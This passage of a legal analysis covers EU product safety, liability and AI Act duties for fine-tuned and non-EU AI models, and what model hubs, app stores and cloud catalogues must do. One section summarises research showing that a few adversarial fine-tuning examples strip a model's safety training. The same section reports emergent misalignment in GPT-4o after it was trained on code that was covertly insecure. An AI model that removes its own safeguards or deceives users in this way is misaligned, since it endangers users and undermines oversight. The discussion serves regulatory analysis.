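If the developer had kept the amount of training data secret and the firm could not estimate it, the substitute threshold for a model without systemic risk would be a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The firm would need roughly 79 billion tokens to reach it, still almost 8,000 times its actual data.

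The compute test is therefore nowhere near met, while the GPSR's conditions might be. Nothing in them depends on the amount of training.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes another weakness of compute thresholds. A developer can train a model to just below a threshold, then pass it with fine-tuning that would not exceed the threshold by itself. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total passes 10²⁵, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but the second company has added only 22% of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg report that the AI Office's preliminary proposal would have made the second company a provider. The rules for modifiers in the Commission's final guidelines do not include that provision, although the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission could still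 find a significant change.

Other simple criteria also have problems. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers a limit on the amount of fine-tuning data. The amount would be relatively easy to measure, but a firm could stop just below the limit, and the rule would miss small fine-tunes that remove safeguards. A rule based on the type of modification would catch more of these but might be too strict, because it ignores how extensive the change is.

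### What small fine-tunes do to safety behaviour

Experiments show that fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous even when it uses little computation. Qi and colleagues (2024), whose results Gomes summarises, fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-2 and OpenAI's hosted model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten examples designed to undermine the safety training were enough to compromise it, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API. Gomes also cites the UK AI Security Institute (2025), which found that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes.

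Those experiments involved deliberate attacks, but Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data made the same two models less safe, which matters more for an ordinary business. They fine-tuned the models on a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, then tested them on 330 harmful requests from eleven categories. The share of requests that produced a harmful answer rose from about 5% to more than 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from below 1% to about 16% for the smallest Llama-2 chat model. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

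Narrow training can also have broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this effect "emergent misalignment". It did not appear in a control experiment in which the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

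These results are compatible with two studies cited in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, which found that fine-tuning mostly enhanced a model's existing abilities or added a thin layer over them, and rarely altered them. If safety training is also a thin layer, a little further training can disturb it and leave the model's abilities largely unchanged. The amount of computation may then be a reasonable proxy for new capabilities, which the Commission mainly wanted to capture, but a poor one for safety.

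The experiments measured answers to test questions, not injuries to consumers, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models might be more robust, and some fine-tunes make a model safer. Given these results, though, a firm cannot assume that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model's safety unchanged, so it has to test the model before and after. A clear rise in dangerous answers would be good evidence that the "level of risk" has increased within the meaning of the GPSR.

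### Hacker and Holweg's classification

Hacker and Holweg, a lawyer and a management scholar, consider three ways to decide when a modifier of a general-purpose model should become its provider under the AI Act. Regulators could treat every fine-tune as substantial unless tests show that the risks are unchanged, which would be a heavy burden for small firms. They could rely on computing power alone, which is clear but misses small, dangerous changes. Hacker and Holweg prefer a combination, in which a modifier becomes a provider if it exceeds the one-third threshold or if "consequence scanning", a structured review of how the change could harm the people it affects, reveals a major risk.

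They apply this test to common modifications as follows.

| Modification | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Usually insubstantial | The weights stay the same; a prompt that demands hate speech, for example, would be different |
| Retrieval from ordinary documents | Usually insubstantial | The model itself does not change |
| Retrieval from sensitive sources, such as nuclear safety data | Possibly substantial | The sources may create a major risk |
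| Light fine-tuning on limited data | Usually insubstantial | The change is small, unless the review shows a higher risk |
| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Substantial | The risks change even with little computation |
| Training on human or AI ratings of answers | Substantial | It reshapes how the model responds |
| Disabling safeguards by altering the weights | Substantial | Users and others face greater danger |
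| Distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one | New model | The smaller model may behave differently |

This is a better guide to danger than computing power alone, but the review depends on people anticipating harm. Emergent misalignment is a problem here because the researchers' training data gave little warning of how broad it would be. Hacker and Holweg cite this research and recommend running the same tests on the original and the modified model, which would catch more surprises. But if every small fine-tune needs such tests, the result is close to the first option, which they considered too burdensome.

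The category for training on ratings is too broad. Developers use this technique to make models safer, and a short run that only teaches a model to give briefer answers would count as a substantial modification unless the firm proved otherwise. The category for light fine-tuning is too lenient because it assumes the result is safe, which the experiments with harmless data contradict.

Hacker and Holweg would also treat a change as insubstantial if it reduces several risks and worsens only one, provided the reduced risks matter most for the system's purpose. That may be sensible policy for the AI Act, but it does not match the GPSR, under which a single new hazard is enough to make a change substantial.

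Their most far-reaching claim is that a new provider under the AI Act should automatically be a new manufacturer under the PLD. They argue that the AI Act is the more specific safety law for AI, so its definition of substantial modification should replace the GPSR's when courts apply the PLD. A single definition would be simpler for businesses.

The AI Act's definition refers to the requirements and conformity assessment for high-risk systems. A companion app is normally subject to neither, so the definition doesn't settle its case. As Hacker and Holweg acknowledge, the PLD's preamble refers to the GPSR in this context, and the Commission states that its guidelines on general-purpose models do not apply to liability. Someone who becomes a provider by making a model more dangerous is plausibly also a manufacturer, but a modifier can be liable as a manufacturer without being a provider, as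 Hacker and Holweg themselves accept.

### Has a developer that invites fine-tuning foreseen it?

Many developers publish instructions for fine-tuning their models and encourage others to do so. A modifier could argue that such a developer has foreseen the change, so it is not substantial under the GPSR.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models offer this argument some indirect support. They justify the duties of large-scale modifiers partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such modifications change systemic risk. This could suggest that providers can foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

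But "foreseen" is narrower than "foreseeable". Under the GPSR, the manufacturer must have foreseen in the initial risk assessment how the product would change, and acknowledging that people will fine-tune the model does not assess any particular risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* takes a similar view of high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Behaviour the provider anticipated is not a substantial modification, but learning the provider did not foresee and test in the conformity assessment may be one.

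The narrow reading is better because a broader one would let a developer free every modifier from the manufacturer's duties with one general sentence, and nobody would have to analyse the new hazards. But under the narrow reading, a developer who assesses fewer modifications passes more responsibility to others, because more modifications count as unforeseen.

An invitation to fine-tune could have a different effect under the PLD, because a modifier becomes a manufacturer under Article 8(2) only if the modification was made outside the original manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), control covers authorising or consenting to someone else's modifications, "including substantial modifications". Many open licences expressly allow anyone to modify the model.

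If a licence that permits modification counts as authorisation, the developer legally controls every fine-tune that strangers make under it. The developer would then lose the defence that the defect arose after release, and the modifier would not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2). The directive's wording supports an injured person who argues this, because the licence gives permission to modify the model, which is more than not prohibiting it.

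A general licence to modify a model should not count as the developer's consent to every modification. The developer does not know who the modifiers are or what data they use, and permission under copyright law is different from approval of a particular change to a product. Similarly, under Recital 18 of the PLD, merely making an integration technically possible does not amount to consent. A court should require something more specific, such as a partnership in which the developer approves the modified version.

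When a model is fine-tuned through an API, the customer uploads training data, and the developer trains the model on its own servers, stores the new weights and can refuse the job. The developer therefore makes the modification itself, which is the clearest form of control under Article 4(5). The Commission's guidelines also suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a general-purpose model.

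### The fine-tuning and volunteer cases

The Dutch firm's fine-tuned companion app very probably meets all four GPSR conditions. Training a model to be someone's friend or partner for months affects safety, because users may become dependent on it or withdraw from other people. These risks are much smaller with a general assistant. The firm made the change for business purposes, and the change was unforeseen unless the Chinese developer had assessed this use. Because the training affects every conversation, the firm's duties as manufacturer cover the whole app.

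The firm would have these duties even without a substantial modification, because it sells the app under its own name. The main practical effect of the fine-tuning is that the firm cannot rely on the developer's safety tests, which were run on a model that behaves differently.

Under the PLD, the firm is a manufacturer because it developed the app. It probably cannot use the modifier's defence and is liable for defects in the original weights as well as for those it introduced. Under the AI Act, it is the provider of the companion app but not of the general-purpose model, because its fine-tuning used 0.00014% of the original computation. Hacker and Holweg's test could lead to a different answer, because a review of a companion for lonely or vulnerable users might well reveal a major risk.

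A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tune to a hub for free does not become a manufacturer under the GPSR or the PLD, because the upload is not a commercial activity. This is true even though the fine-tune may be just as dangerous. The exemption in Article 13(3) probably does not apply, because publishing the fine-tune goes beyond a consumer's own use. The hobbyist's computing power will also normally fall far below the AI Act threshold.

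A hobbyist can therefore substantially modify a model without anyone having a manufacturer's duties for the modification. A business that builds the modified model into a consumer product does take on those duties. It has to assess the original model and the hobbyist's changes together, usually without a risk assessment from the hobbyist. If it knows which model the hobbyist modified, it can at least run the same tests on both versions.

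## Who answers in the EU for a model made outside it?

An authority in Finland can do little with the name of a model's manufacturer if the manufacturer is in Hangzhou and does not respond. Under Article 16 of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), a product may be placed on the EU market only if an economic operator established in the EU, called the responsible person, is responsible for certain tasks connected with it. When goods pass through a warehouse in the EU, someone there takes on this role even if the manufacturer makes no arrangements. A downloaded model does not pass through a warehouse, so it may have no responsible person.

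Article 16 of the GPSR covers chatbots only if the regulation works as a safety net for AI products. If the GPSR's Article 2(1) is read literally, the AI Act's disclosure duty would displace Article 16.

### The four candidates

Article 16 takes its list of candidates from Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the Market Surveillance Regulation:

1. a manufacturer established in the EU
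2. an importer, if the manufacturer is not established in the EU
3. an authorised representative whose written mandate from the manufacturer covers the responsible person's tasks
4. a fulfilment service provider established in the EU, for the products it handles, if none of the others is established there

Manufacturers, importers and fulfilment providers become responsible operators automatically through what they do with the product, while a representative becomes one only by agreement. Distributors are not on the list of responsible operators, so reselling a product does not qualify even a large European retailer for the role.

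The European Commission has described the order in which operators become responsible in two slightly different ways. Its *Guidelines for economic operators and market surveillance authorities* (2021) puts a mandated representative before everyone else, including an importer. Its FAQ, *EU General Product Safety Regulation*, puts the importer before the representative. The 2021 order fits the law better, because the only condition Article 4 sets for the representative is the mandate.

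Only the manufacturer can appoint a representative. If it has not appointed one, a seller outside the EU who wants to ship the product directly to EU buyers has to persuade the manufacturer to do so or keep the product off the EU market.

### The responsible person's tasks

Most of the tasks come from the Market Surveillance Regulation. The GPSR adds regular checks and the reporting of accidents.

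| Task | What it could involve for a model's weights |
|---|---|
| Verify that the technical documentation exists and make sure authorities can get it | Obtaining the developer's risk analysis, or a firm promise to supply it |
| Answer an authority's reasoned request in a language the authority easily understands | Translating test results from Chinese |
| Tell the authorities about a suspected risk | Reporting that the model recommends dangerous doses of medicines |
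| Make sure that somebody corrects the problem or, if that is impossible, reduces the risk | Getting the developer to replace the file and publish a warning |
| Ensure that the authorities learn of known accidents, if the manufacturer is outside the EU | Reporting a poisoning caused by the model's advice |
| Check regularly, where the risks warrant it, that the product matches its documentation and has the required labels and instructions | Repeating some of the developer's safety tests on the published file |
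| Give a name, a postal address and an electronic address with the product | Adding them to a text file in the download |

The duty to report accidents covers deaths and serious effects on health, including illnesses and temporary effects. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an online offer must also show the responsible person's name and addresses. For a model, an address in a text file inside the download is more useful than one on the hub's page, because the file can be included with each copy.

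The rules are less clear on how far the responsible person must itself correct a dangerous product. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidelines, an operator with no such duty under other rules need only make sure that somebody acts, for example by asking the manufacturer and verifying the result. The checklist in the Commission's 2025 GPSR guidelines is stricter, saying "do it yourself!" if the manufacturer has not acted. The legal text requires the operator to make sure that corrective action is taken, which is closer to the 2021 wording. A warehouse can stop sending out a dangerous lamp, but a representative with no access to the developer's hub account cannot replace a model file and could do little beyond publishing a warning.

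### Who imports a download?

In the download case, the Chinese developer's page is not directed at EU consumers, so the weights probably need no responsible person under the GPSR. But the developer might also publish a version small enough for a laptop, on pages in German and Polish that invite people to install it at home. That version would need a responsible person if weights are a product and the release is commercial.

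The developer is not established in the EU. A European subsidiary would not change this by itself, because it is a separate company. The developer could, however, give the subsidiary a mandate.

An EU firm that builds a chatbot on the weights does not import them, because it places the chatbot, not the weights, on the EU market. The firm is the chatbot's manufacturer because the chatbot carries its name. Similarly, under the European Commission's 2021 guidelines on physical goods, there is no importer when an EU company places a foreign-made product on the market under its own name.

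A company that downloads the model for its own staff is not an importer in the legal sense, because it has not supplied a product. The same is true of someone who installs the model at home.

The hub in the download case cannot be an importer, because it is a US company and an importer must be established in the EU. It otherwise looks more like an importer, since it sends the file to people in the EU. But even a hub based in Paris would have a good argument that the developer supplies the model and the hub only stores it at the developer's request.

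A business could become an importer by passing the model on. Suppose a shop in Valencia sells the Chinese developer's model on memory sticks, with Spanish instructions and under the developer's name. If each copy counts as a separate unit, the shop places its copies on the market as their importer and is the responsible person for them. If all copies of a version count as one unit, the developer placed that version on the EU market when it first uploaded it for EU users, so the shop is only a distributor. This second reading is awkward because nobody could then import a version that its developer has already released in the EU.

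A direct download therefore usually has no importer. An authorised representative could fill the gap, since the role does not require physical goods. The mandate must cover all the responsible person's tasks, which go beyond the minimum tasks of an ordinary GPSR representative, and the representative must have the means to carry them out. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the mandate may include writing the technical documentation, but the manufacturer remains responsible for it. A developer that wants to comply can do so by contracting with a representative. If it does not want to, the only remaining candidate is a fulfilment service provider.

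### Is a hosting company a fulfilment service provider?

To count as a fulfilment service provider, a company must offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. If this definition covered companies that host files, a host established in the EU would become the responsible operator when a foreign developer did nothing to fill that role.

The argument for treating hosting companies as fulfilment service providers starts from the scope of the GPSR. The Commission reads the regulation as covering intangible products, and Article 16 applies to every product the regulation covers. A hosting company stores someone else's file and sends it to whoever requests it, which resembles warehousing and dispatching. A content delivery network does much the same with temporary copies on servers close to users. Legislators added fulfilment providers to the list of responsible operators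 because warehouses were doing an importer's work, and a host that delivers a foreign developer's software to thousands of European homes could be doing the same.

The opposing argument relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. The European Commission's 2021 guidelines describe a business that stores goods in the EU, packs and addresses them, and hands them to a carrier. The definition excludes postal, parcel delivery and freight services. If it covered digital delivery, one would expect it to exclude telecommunications networks too.

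The structure of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation provides a stronger objection. It separately defines "information society service provider", which broadly covers online services. Article 7 requires these providers to help authorities, on request and in specific cases, deal with risks from products offered for sale through their services. That duty is much lighter than the responsible person's. Legislators who gave online services this limited role are unlikely to have also made them responsible persons through a definition that describes warehouse work.

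The wide reading would also be hard to apply. Under the 2021 guidelines, a fulfilment provider should ask a client, before accepting any goods, whether another operator in the EU already has the role. A hub, which accepts uploads automatically, could add this question to its upload form, but it would then have to verify documentation for every commercial consumer model whose developer left the answer blank. Even for physical goods, many authorities had trouble interpreting "addressing" and "dispatching", according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the implementation of Article 4* (2025).

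A court would probably reject the wide reading. If a court did accept it, the definition would fit a hub better than a content delivery network, which resembles the carriers that the definition excludes. The provider would still have to be established in the EU, so a US hub that merely rents servers in Frankfurt would probably not be covered. As the law stands, a foreign developer that offers software directly to EU consumers and appoints no representative breaks Article 16, but nobody in the EU becomes responsible in its place.

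### The AI Act's representative for general-purpose models

The AI Act has a separate rule for general-purpose models. It applies to their providers wherever they are established, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before it places a model on the EU market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the article. The mandate must allow the representative to:

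- verify that the provider has written the technical documentation and fulfilled its other duties for the model
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model is placed on the market
- give the AI Office the information it needs to judge compliance
- cooperate with authorities on the model, including when it is part of other companies' AI systems

The mandate must also let the authorities contact the representative in addition to the provider, or instead of it.

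An AI Act representative has to verify that the provider has met its obligations, which is the difficult part of the job. For a model with systemic risk, those obligations include adversarial testing and cybersecurity. A small agency could collect the provider's reports on these subjects, much as it can check that a toy company's safety file exists, but it could hardly judge them.

| | Responsible person under the GPSR | Representative under Article 54 of the AI Act |
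|---|---|---|
| Needed for | Consumer products covered by Article 16 | General-purpose models from providers outside the EU |
| Who can fill the role without a mandate | EU manufacturer, importer or fulfilment provider | Nobody |
| Open-source exemption | None, if the supply is commercial | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Deals mainly with | National market surveillance authorities | The AI Office |
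| If the developer breaks the rules or will not cooperate | Can step down, on the Commission's reading | Must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why |

The open-source exemption removes the duty to appoint a representative for many of the models that people can copy most freely. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission justifies the open-source exemptions by citing these models' benefits for research and innovation and the transparency that comes with openness. This is a reasonable argument for waiving documentation, since anyone can examine the weights, but a weaker one for waiving the representative, because published weights do not give an authority anyone in the EU to contact.

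The exemption can also end after a model's release, because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a freely available model might then have to appoint a representative months after people began copying the model's files.

### Which developers have appointed a representative?

Article 54 does not create a public register of representatives. A representative shows its mandate to the AI Office on request, so outsiders cannot easily compile a list of who holds one. The public summaries of training data are a better place to look, because the Commission's template has a field for the representative's name. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries that could take on the role, but Article 54 requires a written mandate.

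Many Chinese developers may not need a representative for their open-weight models. DeepSeek, for example, reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual estimate, this took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek released an updated version under the permissive MIT licence in March 2025. Unless the Commission designates the model, that version probably qualifies for the exemption. Even without the exemption, the company would have until 2 August 2027 to comply, because the Act gives extra time for models placed on the market before August 2025.

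The absence of a named representative therefore does not prove a breach. It would suggest one more strongly for a recent closed model that a Chinese company offers to EU customers through an API, or for an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information directly to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer, regards the requests as a sign of active enforcement and warns that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Mätzler founded Prighter, which sells representation services, and so has a commercial interest in providers taking the requests seriously.

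### What can a representative do about copied weights?

Suppose the Chinese developer has appointed an agency in Lisbon as the responsible person for its laptop model. After 40,000 people in the EU have downloaded the model, a Finnish authority discovers that it recommends dangerous doses of a common painkiller.

The authority can write to the agency in Lisbon and demand the risk analysis. The agency has to supply it or get the developer to do so, and must press the developer to correct the model. It can ask the developer for a corrected version, a warning on the model's page and the removal of the old file. These steps protect people who have not yet downloaded the model, but neither the agency nor the developer can alter the 40,000 existing copies. The law partly allows for this by requiring the agency to reduce the risk if correction is impossible, and a public warning might be enough.

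If the developer doesn't reply, the agency has little power over it. The European Commission's 2021 guidelines suggest that the agency first remind the developer of its obligations and, if that fails, try to end the relationship. A member state can penalise the agency for neglecting its own tasks, but the developer remains responsible for the model's safety. If the agency resigns, it protects itself, but the authority no longer has a contact.

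It is also unclear whether the developer would then have to stop the downloads. Article 16 prohibits placing a product on the market without a responsible person. If each copy is a unit, every later download breaks this rule. If the unit is the version, the developer placed it on the market while the agency still held the mandate, and later downloads only make it available. The guidelines assume that a resignation stops further supply, which follows more easily if each copy is a unit.

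A representative is still useful, because an authority that knows whom to contact usually seems to get a reply. In the European Commission's 2025 report, 72% of the authorities surveyed said that responsible operators answered always or in most cases when a product might not comply. The figure is only a rough guide, because these operators supplied physical goods and no authorised representative took part in the survey.

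### Sanctions for having nobody

Article 44 of the GPSR lets each member state set its own penalties for placing a product on the market without a responsible person, and requires only that they be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The fine for the same model can therefore differ between Finland and Portugal.

An authority can also order the developer to appoint a representative and, if it refuses, prohibit the supply of the model or order its withdrawal. These orders are hard to enforce against a company with no assets or staff in the EU. Authorities can have online content removed or access to a website restricted only as a last resort against a serious risk, and a missing representative is not a serious risk in itself. The authority would first have to show that the model poses such a risk, without a contact in the EU who could supply the developer's documents.

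The AI Act sets the same maximum penalty everywhere. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict their models' access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate models and require corrective measures, according to an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). These powers over general-purpose models do not depend on national authorities, which matters because by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points for market surveillance under the Act.

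The Commission's most severe measure is to have a model withdrawn or recalled. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026, in response to incidents involving OpenAI's agents, that this was possible "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If a provider's only failure is not having a representative, a request to appoint one, followed by a fine, would be more proportionate.

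Businesses that build on a model can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to appoint a representative, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A firm has little reason to complain about a supplier it depends on, but it might if the supplier stopped answering its questions.

Fines are a real threat to a developer that sells API access to European companies, because it has EU income to lose. They matter much less to one that only publishes model files and has no business in the EU.

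### The resale and download cases

In the resale case, the German firm is the responsible person for its chatbot because it is a manufacturer established in the EU. The US developer needs no responsible person under the GPSR for API access that it sells only to businesses. But it does need a representative under the AI Act, because the open-source exemption does not cover its closed model. The German firm does not have to appoint that representative, and does not become the representative if the developer fails to appoint one.

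The outcome could be different for the IT company in Lyon that sells subscriptions to a US developer's chatbot under the developer's name. If the developer already offers the same chatbot directly to EU consumers, the Lyon company is probably a distributor and cannot be the responsible person in that role, so the developer has to appoint a representative. The Lyon company should ask for the representative's details before it advertises the chatbot, because its online offer must include them.

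In the download case, the EU firm is the responsible person for the chatbot it builds on the Chinese developer's weights. It must answer the authorities' questions with its own risk analysis and tests, because the GPSR gives it no right to those of the developer. The developer must appoint a representative under the AI Act if the licence is too restrictive for the open-source exemption or the model has systemic risk. Otherwise, nobody in the EU has to answer for the weights themselves.

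If the developer avoids that duty by excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use, the Commission considers the EU firm to be the model's provider. The firm needs no representative because it is established in the EU, but it takes on a provider's duties for a model it did not train.

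## What must model hubs, app stores and cloud catalogues do?

When a developer outside the EU appoints no representative, the platform that offers its model may be the only business in the chain that a European authority can reach. Just storing the files probably does not make a hosting company the responsible person, but the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) has separate duties for "providers of online marketplaces", which must take down dangerous products when an authority orders it and show buyers who made a product. These duties fit an app store fairly well but fit a hub of free downloads badly, mainly because the rules refer to a "sale".

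### Consumers, traders and sales

Under Article 3(14) of the GPSR, a marketplace provider runs an intermediary service with an online interface that "allows consumers to conclude distance contracts with traders for the sale of products".

The interface can be any software, including a website or an app. In EU consumer law, a distance contract is one that a trader and a consumer conclude without meeting in person, under a scheme organised for making contracts at a distance. Clicking to accept a licence can probably create such a contract.

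A consumer is a natural person acting outside their trade or profession. A trader is any person or company acting for business purposes, so a self-employed programmer can be one. A hub could qualify even if most of its users are engineers at work, because the platform only has to allow contracts between traders and consumers.

The GPSR does not define "sale", which normally implies a price. Legislators wrote "free of charge" where they wanted to include free products, as in the definition of making available on the market, but they did not do so here.

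Even a contract for paid software may not be a sale. In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a customer who pays for a permanent licence and downloads a copy of the program has bought that copy. But that case concerned copyright, and a monthly subscription to a remote chatbot gives the customer neither a copy nor a permanent right. The GPSR also takes its definition of a distance contract from the Consumer Rights Directive, whose preamble states that contracts for downloaded content are neither sales nor service contracts for that directive's purposes.

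A court could still read "sale" broadly. The European Commission counts apps and chatbots as products, and they would rarely be on a marketplace if only permanent licences counted as sales. Article 22 of the GPSR also requires platforms to report accidents caused by products "made available" on their marketplace, a term that includes free supply. These arguments are strong enough to cover subscriptions but not a platform on which nobody ever pays, because "sale" would then have no meaning.

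### Four kinds of platform

In the download case, the US hub is an intermediary, because the Chinese developer decides what to upload and on what terms. The developer is a trader if it publishes models to promote its business, and some of the people who download them are consumers, but the hub is not a marketplace because there is no sale. In the volunteer case, there is neither a sale nor a trader. Selling storage space to users does not make a hub a marketplace, because the hub is selling its own service. It would become one if it let developers charge consumers for models.

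An app store where developers sell apps to the public meets every part of the definition. Free apps in the same store are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a platform's role depends on the service it offers "for a given product", so a store might be a marketplace for a paid app but not for a free one. The wording of Article 22 also varies, as the duty to process safety notices concerns products "offered for sale", while the duty to obey authorities concerns any "offer of a dangerous product". Many free chatbot apps sell subscriptions inside the app, which makes it much harder to argue that there is no sale.

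A marketplace must serve consumers, which cloud catalogues usually do not. If only businesses can open an account, the catalogue is not a marketplace. Even if anyone with a payment card can register, the catalogue may not qualify, because customers pay to use a model by the amount of text and do not buy it. If the cloud company contracts with customers in its own name, it is a supplier rather than an intermediary.

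OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a store for custom chatbots, in January 2024. Users write instructions for a version of ChatGPT, can add files, and publish the result for others. People who use one of these chatbots normally buy nothing from the chatbot's author, who may be a hobbyist, and the conversation runs on OpenAI's model under OpenAI's subscription. Character.AI, the app in the *Garcia* case, also lets users create characters for other users. Companies that run such services look more like manufacturers whose customers have configured the product than like intermediaries.

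| Platform | Intermediary? | Consumers and traders? | Sale? | Marketplace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with free downloads | Yes | Sometimes | No | Probably not |
| App store | Yes, unless it sells in its own name | Yes | Yes for paid apps, doubtful for free ones | Yes, at least for paid apps |
| Cloud catalogue for businesses | Depends on the contract | No consumers | Doubtful | No |
| Store of custom chatbots | Doubtful, since the platform runs the model | Authors are often not traders | Usually not | Probably not |

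### Platforms with an operator's duties

A platform that falls outside the definition may have heavier duties instead. Under the Commission's guidelines, a platform that also provides an economic operator's service for a product has that operator's duties for it. An app store that resells chatbots in its own name is therefore a manufacturer if it uses its own brand, and otherwise a distributor or importer. A hub that compresses a model and commercially releases the result as its own consumer version could also be a manufacturer.

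An authority might go further and argue that every commercial hub is a distributor, because the rules also cover free supply and the hub's servers send the file to the consumer. A hub would then have to check each consumer model, as a distributor must, before publishing it.

That argument is too broad. An app store's servers also send the file to the consumer, so every app store would be a distributor of every app, and the marketplace category, with its lighter duties, would hardly ever apply to software. The more natural reading is that the uploader supplies the model and the hub stores it on the uploader's behalf. A hub would have a weaker case against being a distributor if it selected models for home users, tested them and offered its own installer, because it would then be choosing what consumers get.

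### What Article 22 requires

If the Dutch firm from the fine-tuning case sells its companion app through an app store that qualifies as a marketplace, the store mainly has to handle information and react quickly. The store does not have to test the app or analyse its risks.

| Duty of the marketplace | Deadline | Applies to small platforms? |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the Safety Gate Portal, the EU's website on dangerous products, and give a contact point for authorities | None stated | Yes |
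| Give consumers a contact point for safety problems | None stated | Yes |
| Carry out an authority's order to remove an offer of a dangerous product, block access to it or display a warning | Two working days after receiving the order | Yes |
| Process a safety notice from a user or anyone else | Three working days after receiving the notice | Yes |
| Notify buyers directly of a recall it knows about, and publish the recall | None stated | Yes |
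| Report dangerous products and serious accidents to the authorities | Immediately for products, without undue delay for accidents | Yes |
| Design listings to show the manufacturer, the responsible person if the manufacturer is outside the EU, a picture and other identification, and any warnings | Continuous | No |
| Use the Safety Gate Portal for random checks of products | Continuous | No |
| Suspend traders who frequently offer non-compliant products | After a warning, for a reasonable period | No |

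Both deadlines are outer limits, since the platform must act without undue delay. The store must obey an order, but after processing a notice it can decide to keep the app.

An order can extend to all identical offers, as long as automated tools can find them reliably and the platform does not have to assess the content itself. This would work for exact copies of a model file, because they all have the same digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Compressing the model or training it a little further changes the fingerprint, so the search would miss the modified version.

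These duties apply even if Article 2(1) is read literally, so that the AI Act displaces other parts of the GPSR. On that reading, the store would have to provide space for a responsible person's details even though the chatbot would not need to have a responsible person. This is another reason to doubt that legislators intended the literal reading.

### The Digital Services Act

Article 22 of the GPSR builds on the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, which covers online intermediaries of all kinds. Under the DSA, a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it does know. The DSA also bars any general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. In return, Article 16 of the DSA requires every host to let people report illegal content and to decide on their reports carefully and in good time. For product safety notices to marketplaces,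 the GPSR sets a deadline of three working days.

The DSA is also broader because its rules on traders cover platforms that let consumers conclude distance contracts with traders, whether or not those contracts are "for the sale of products". An app store therefore has to identify the traders who offer subscriptions through it, even if a court decides that a subscription is not a sale.

App stores can enforce this strictly. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *DSA Trader Status "In Review" for 6 Days* (2026), an individual developer in Germany complained that a football prediction game was unavailable in all 27 EU countries while Apple reviewed the developer's trader details. The game was available in 146 other countries at the time. A store that can withhold an app over a missing telephone number could also withhold one because it lacks a responsible person.

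A hub of free models still has the basic duties of a host. A consumer group, for example, could report a dangerous model to the hub under Article 16 of the DSA, although the three-day deadline applies only if the hub is a marketplace. If the report makes clear that the model is illegal and the hub leaves it online, the hub risks losing its protection from liability.

The last three duties in the table do not apply to small and micro-enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A start-up of this size that runs a marketplace for fine-tuned models does not have to design its listings to display the manufacturer's details, but its internal processes must still allow traders to supply those details.

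This relief ends if the Commission designates the business as a very large online platform, generally one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such platforms must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Apple's *App Store* (2025) is the company's third report under this duty. Under the same rules, the Commission gave the shopping platform Temu until 28 August 2026 to submit a plan for correcting shortcomings in how it deals with illegal goods, according to the European Consumer Centre Spain (2026).

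### When is the platform itself liable?

A marketplace that breaks Article 22 can face a penalty, but an injured user needs a different legal basis for compensation. Article 8(4) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive (PLD) provides one, and it has no counterpart in the 1985 directive. It applies to platforms that let consumers conclude distance contracts with traders and are not economic operators. Like the DSA, it does not require a sale.

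Such a platform is liable for a defective product only if all of the following are true:

- The injured person cannot identify a manufacturer, importer or other primarily liable operator established in the EU.
- The platform presented the product, or enabled the transaction, in a way that would make an average consumer believe that the platform or someone under its control was providing it.
- The injured person asked the platform to identify such an operator, or the distributor that supplied the product, and it failed to do so within one month.

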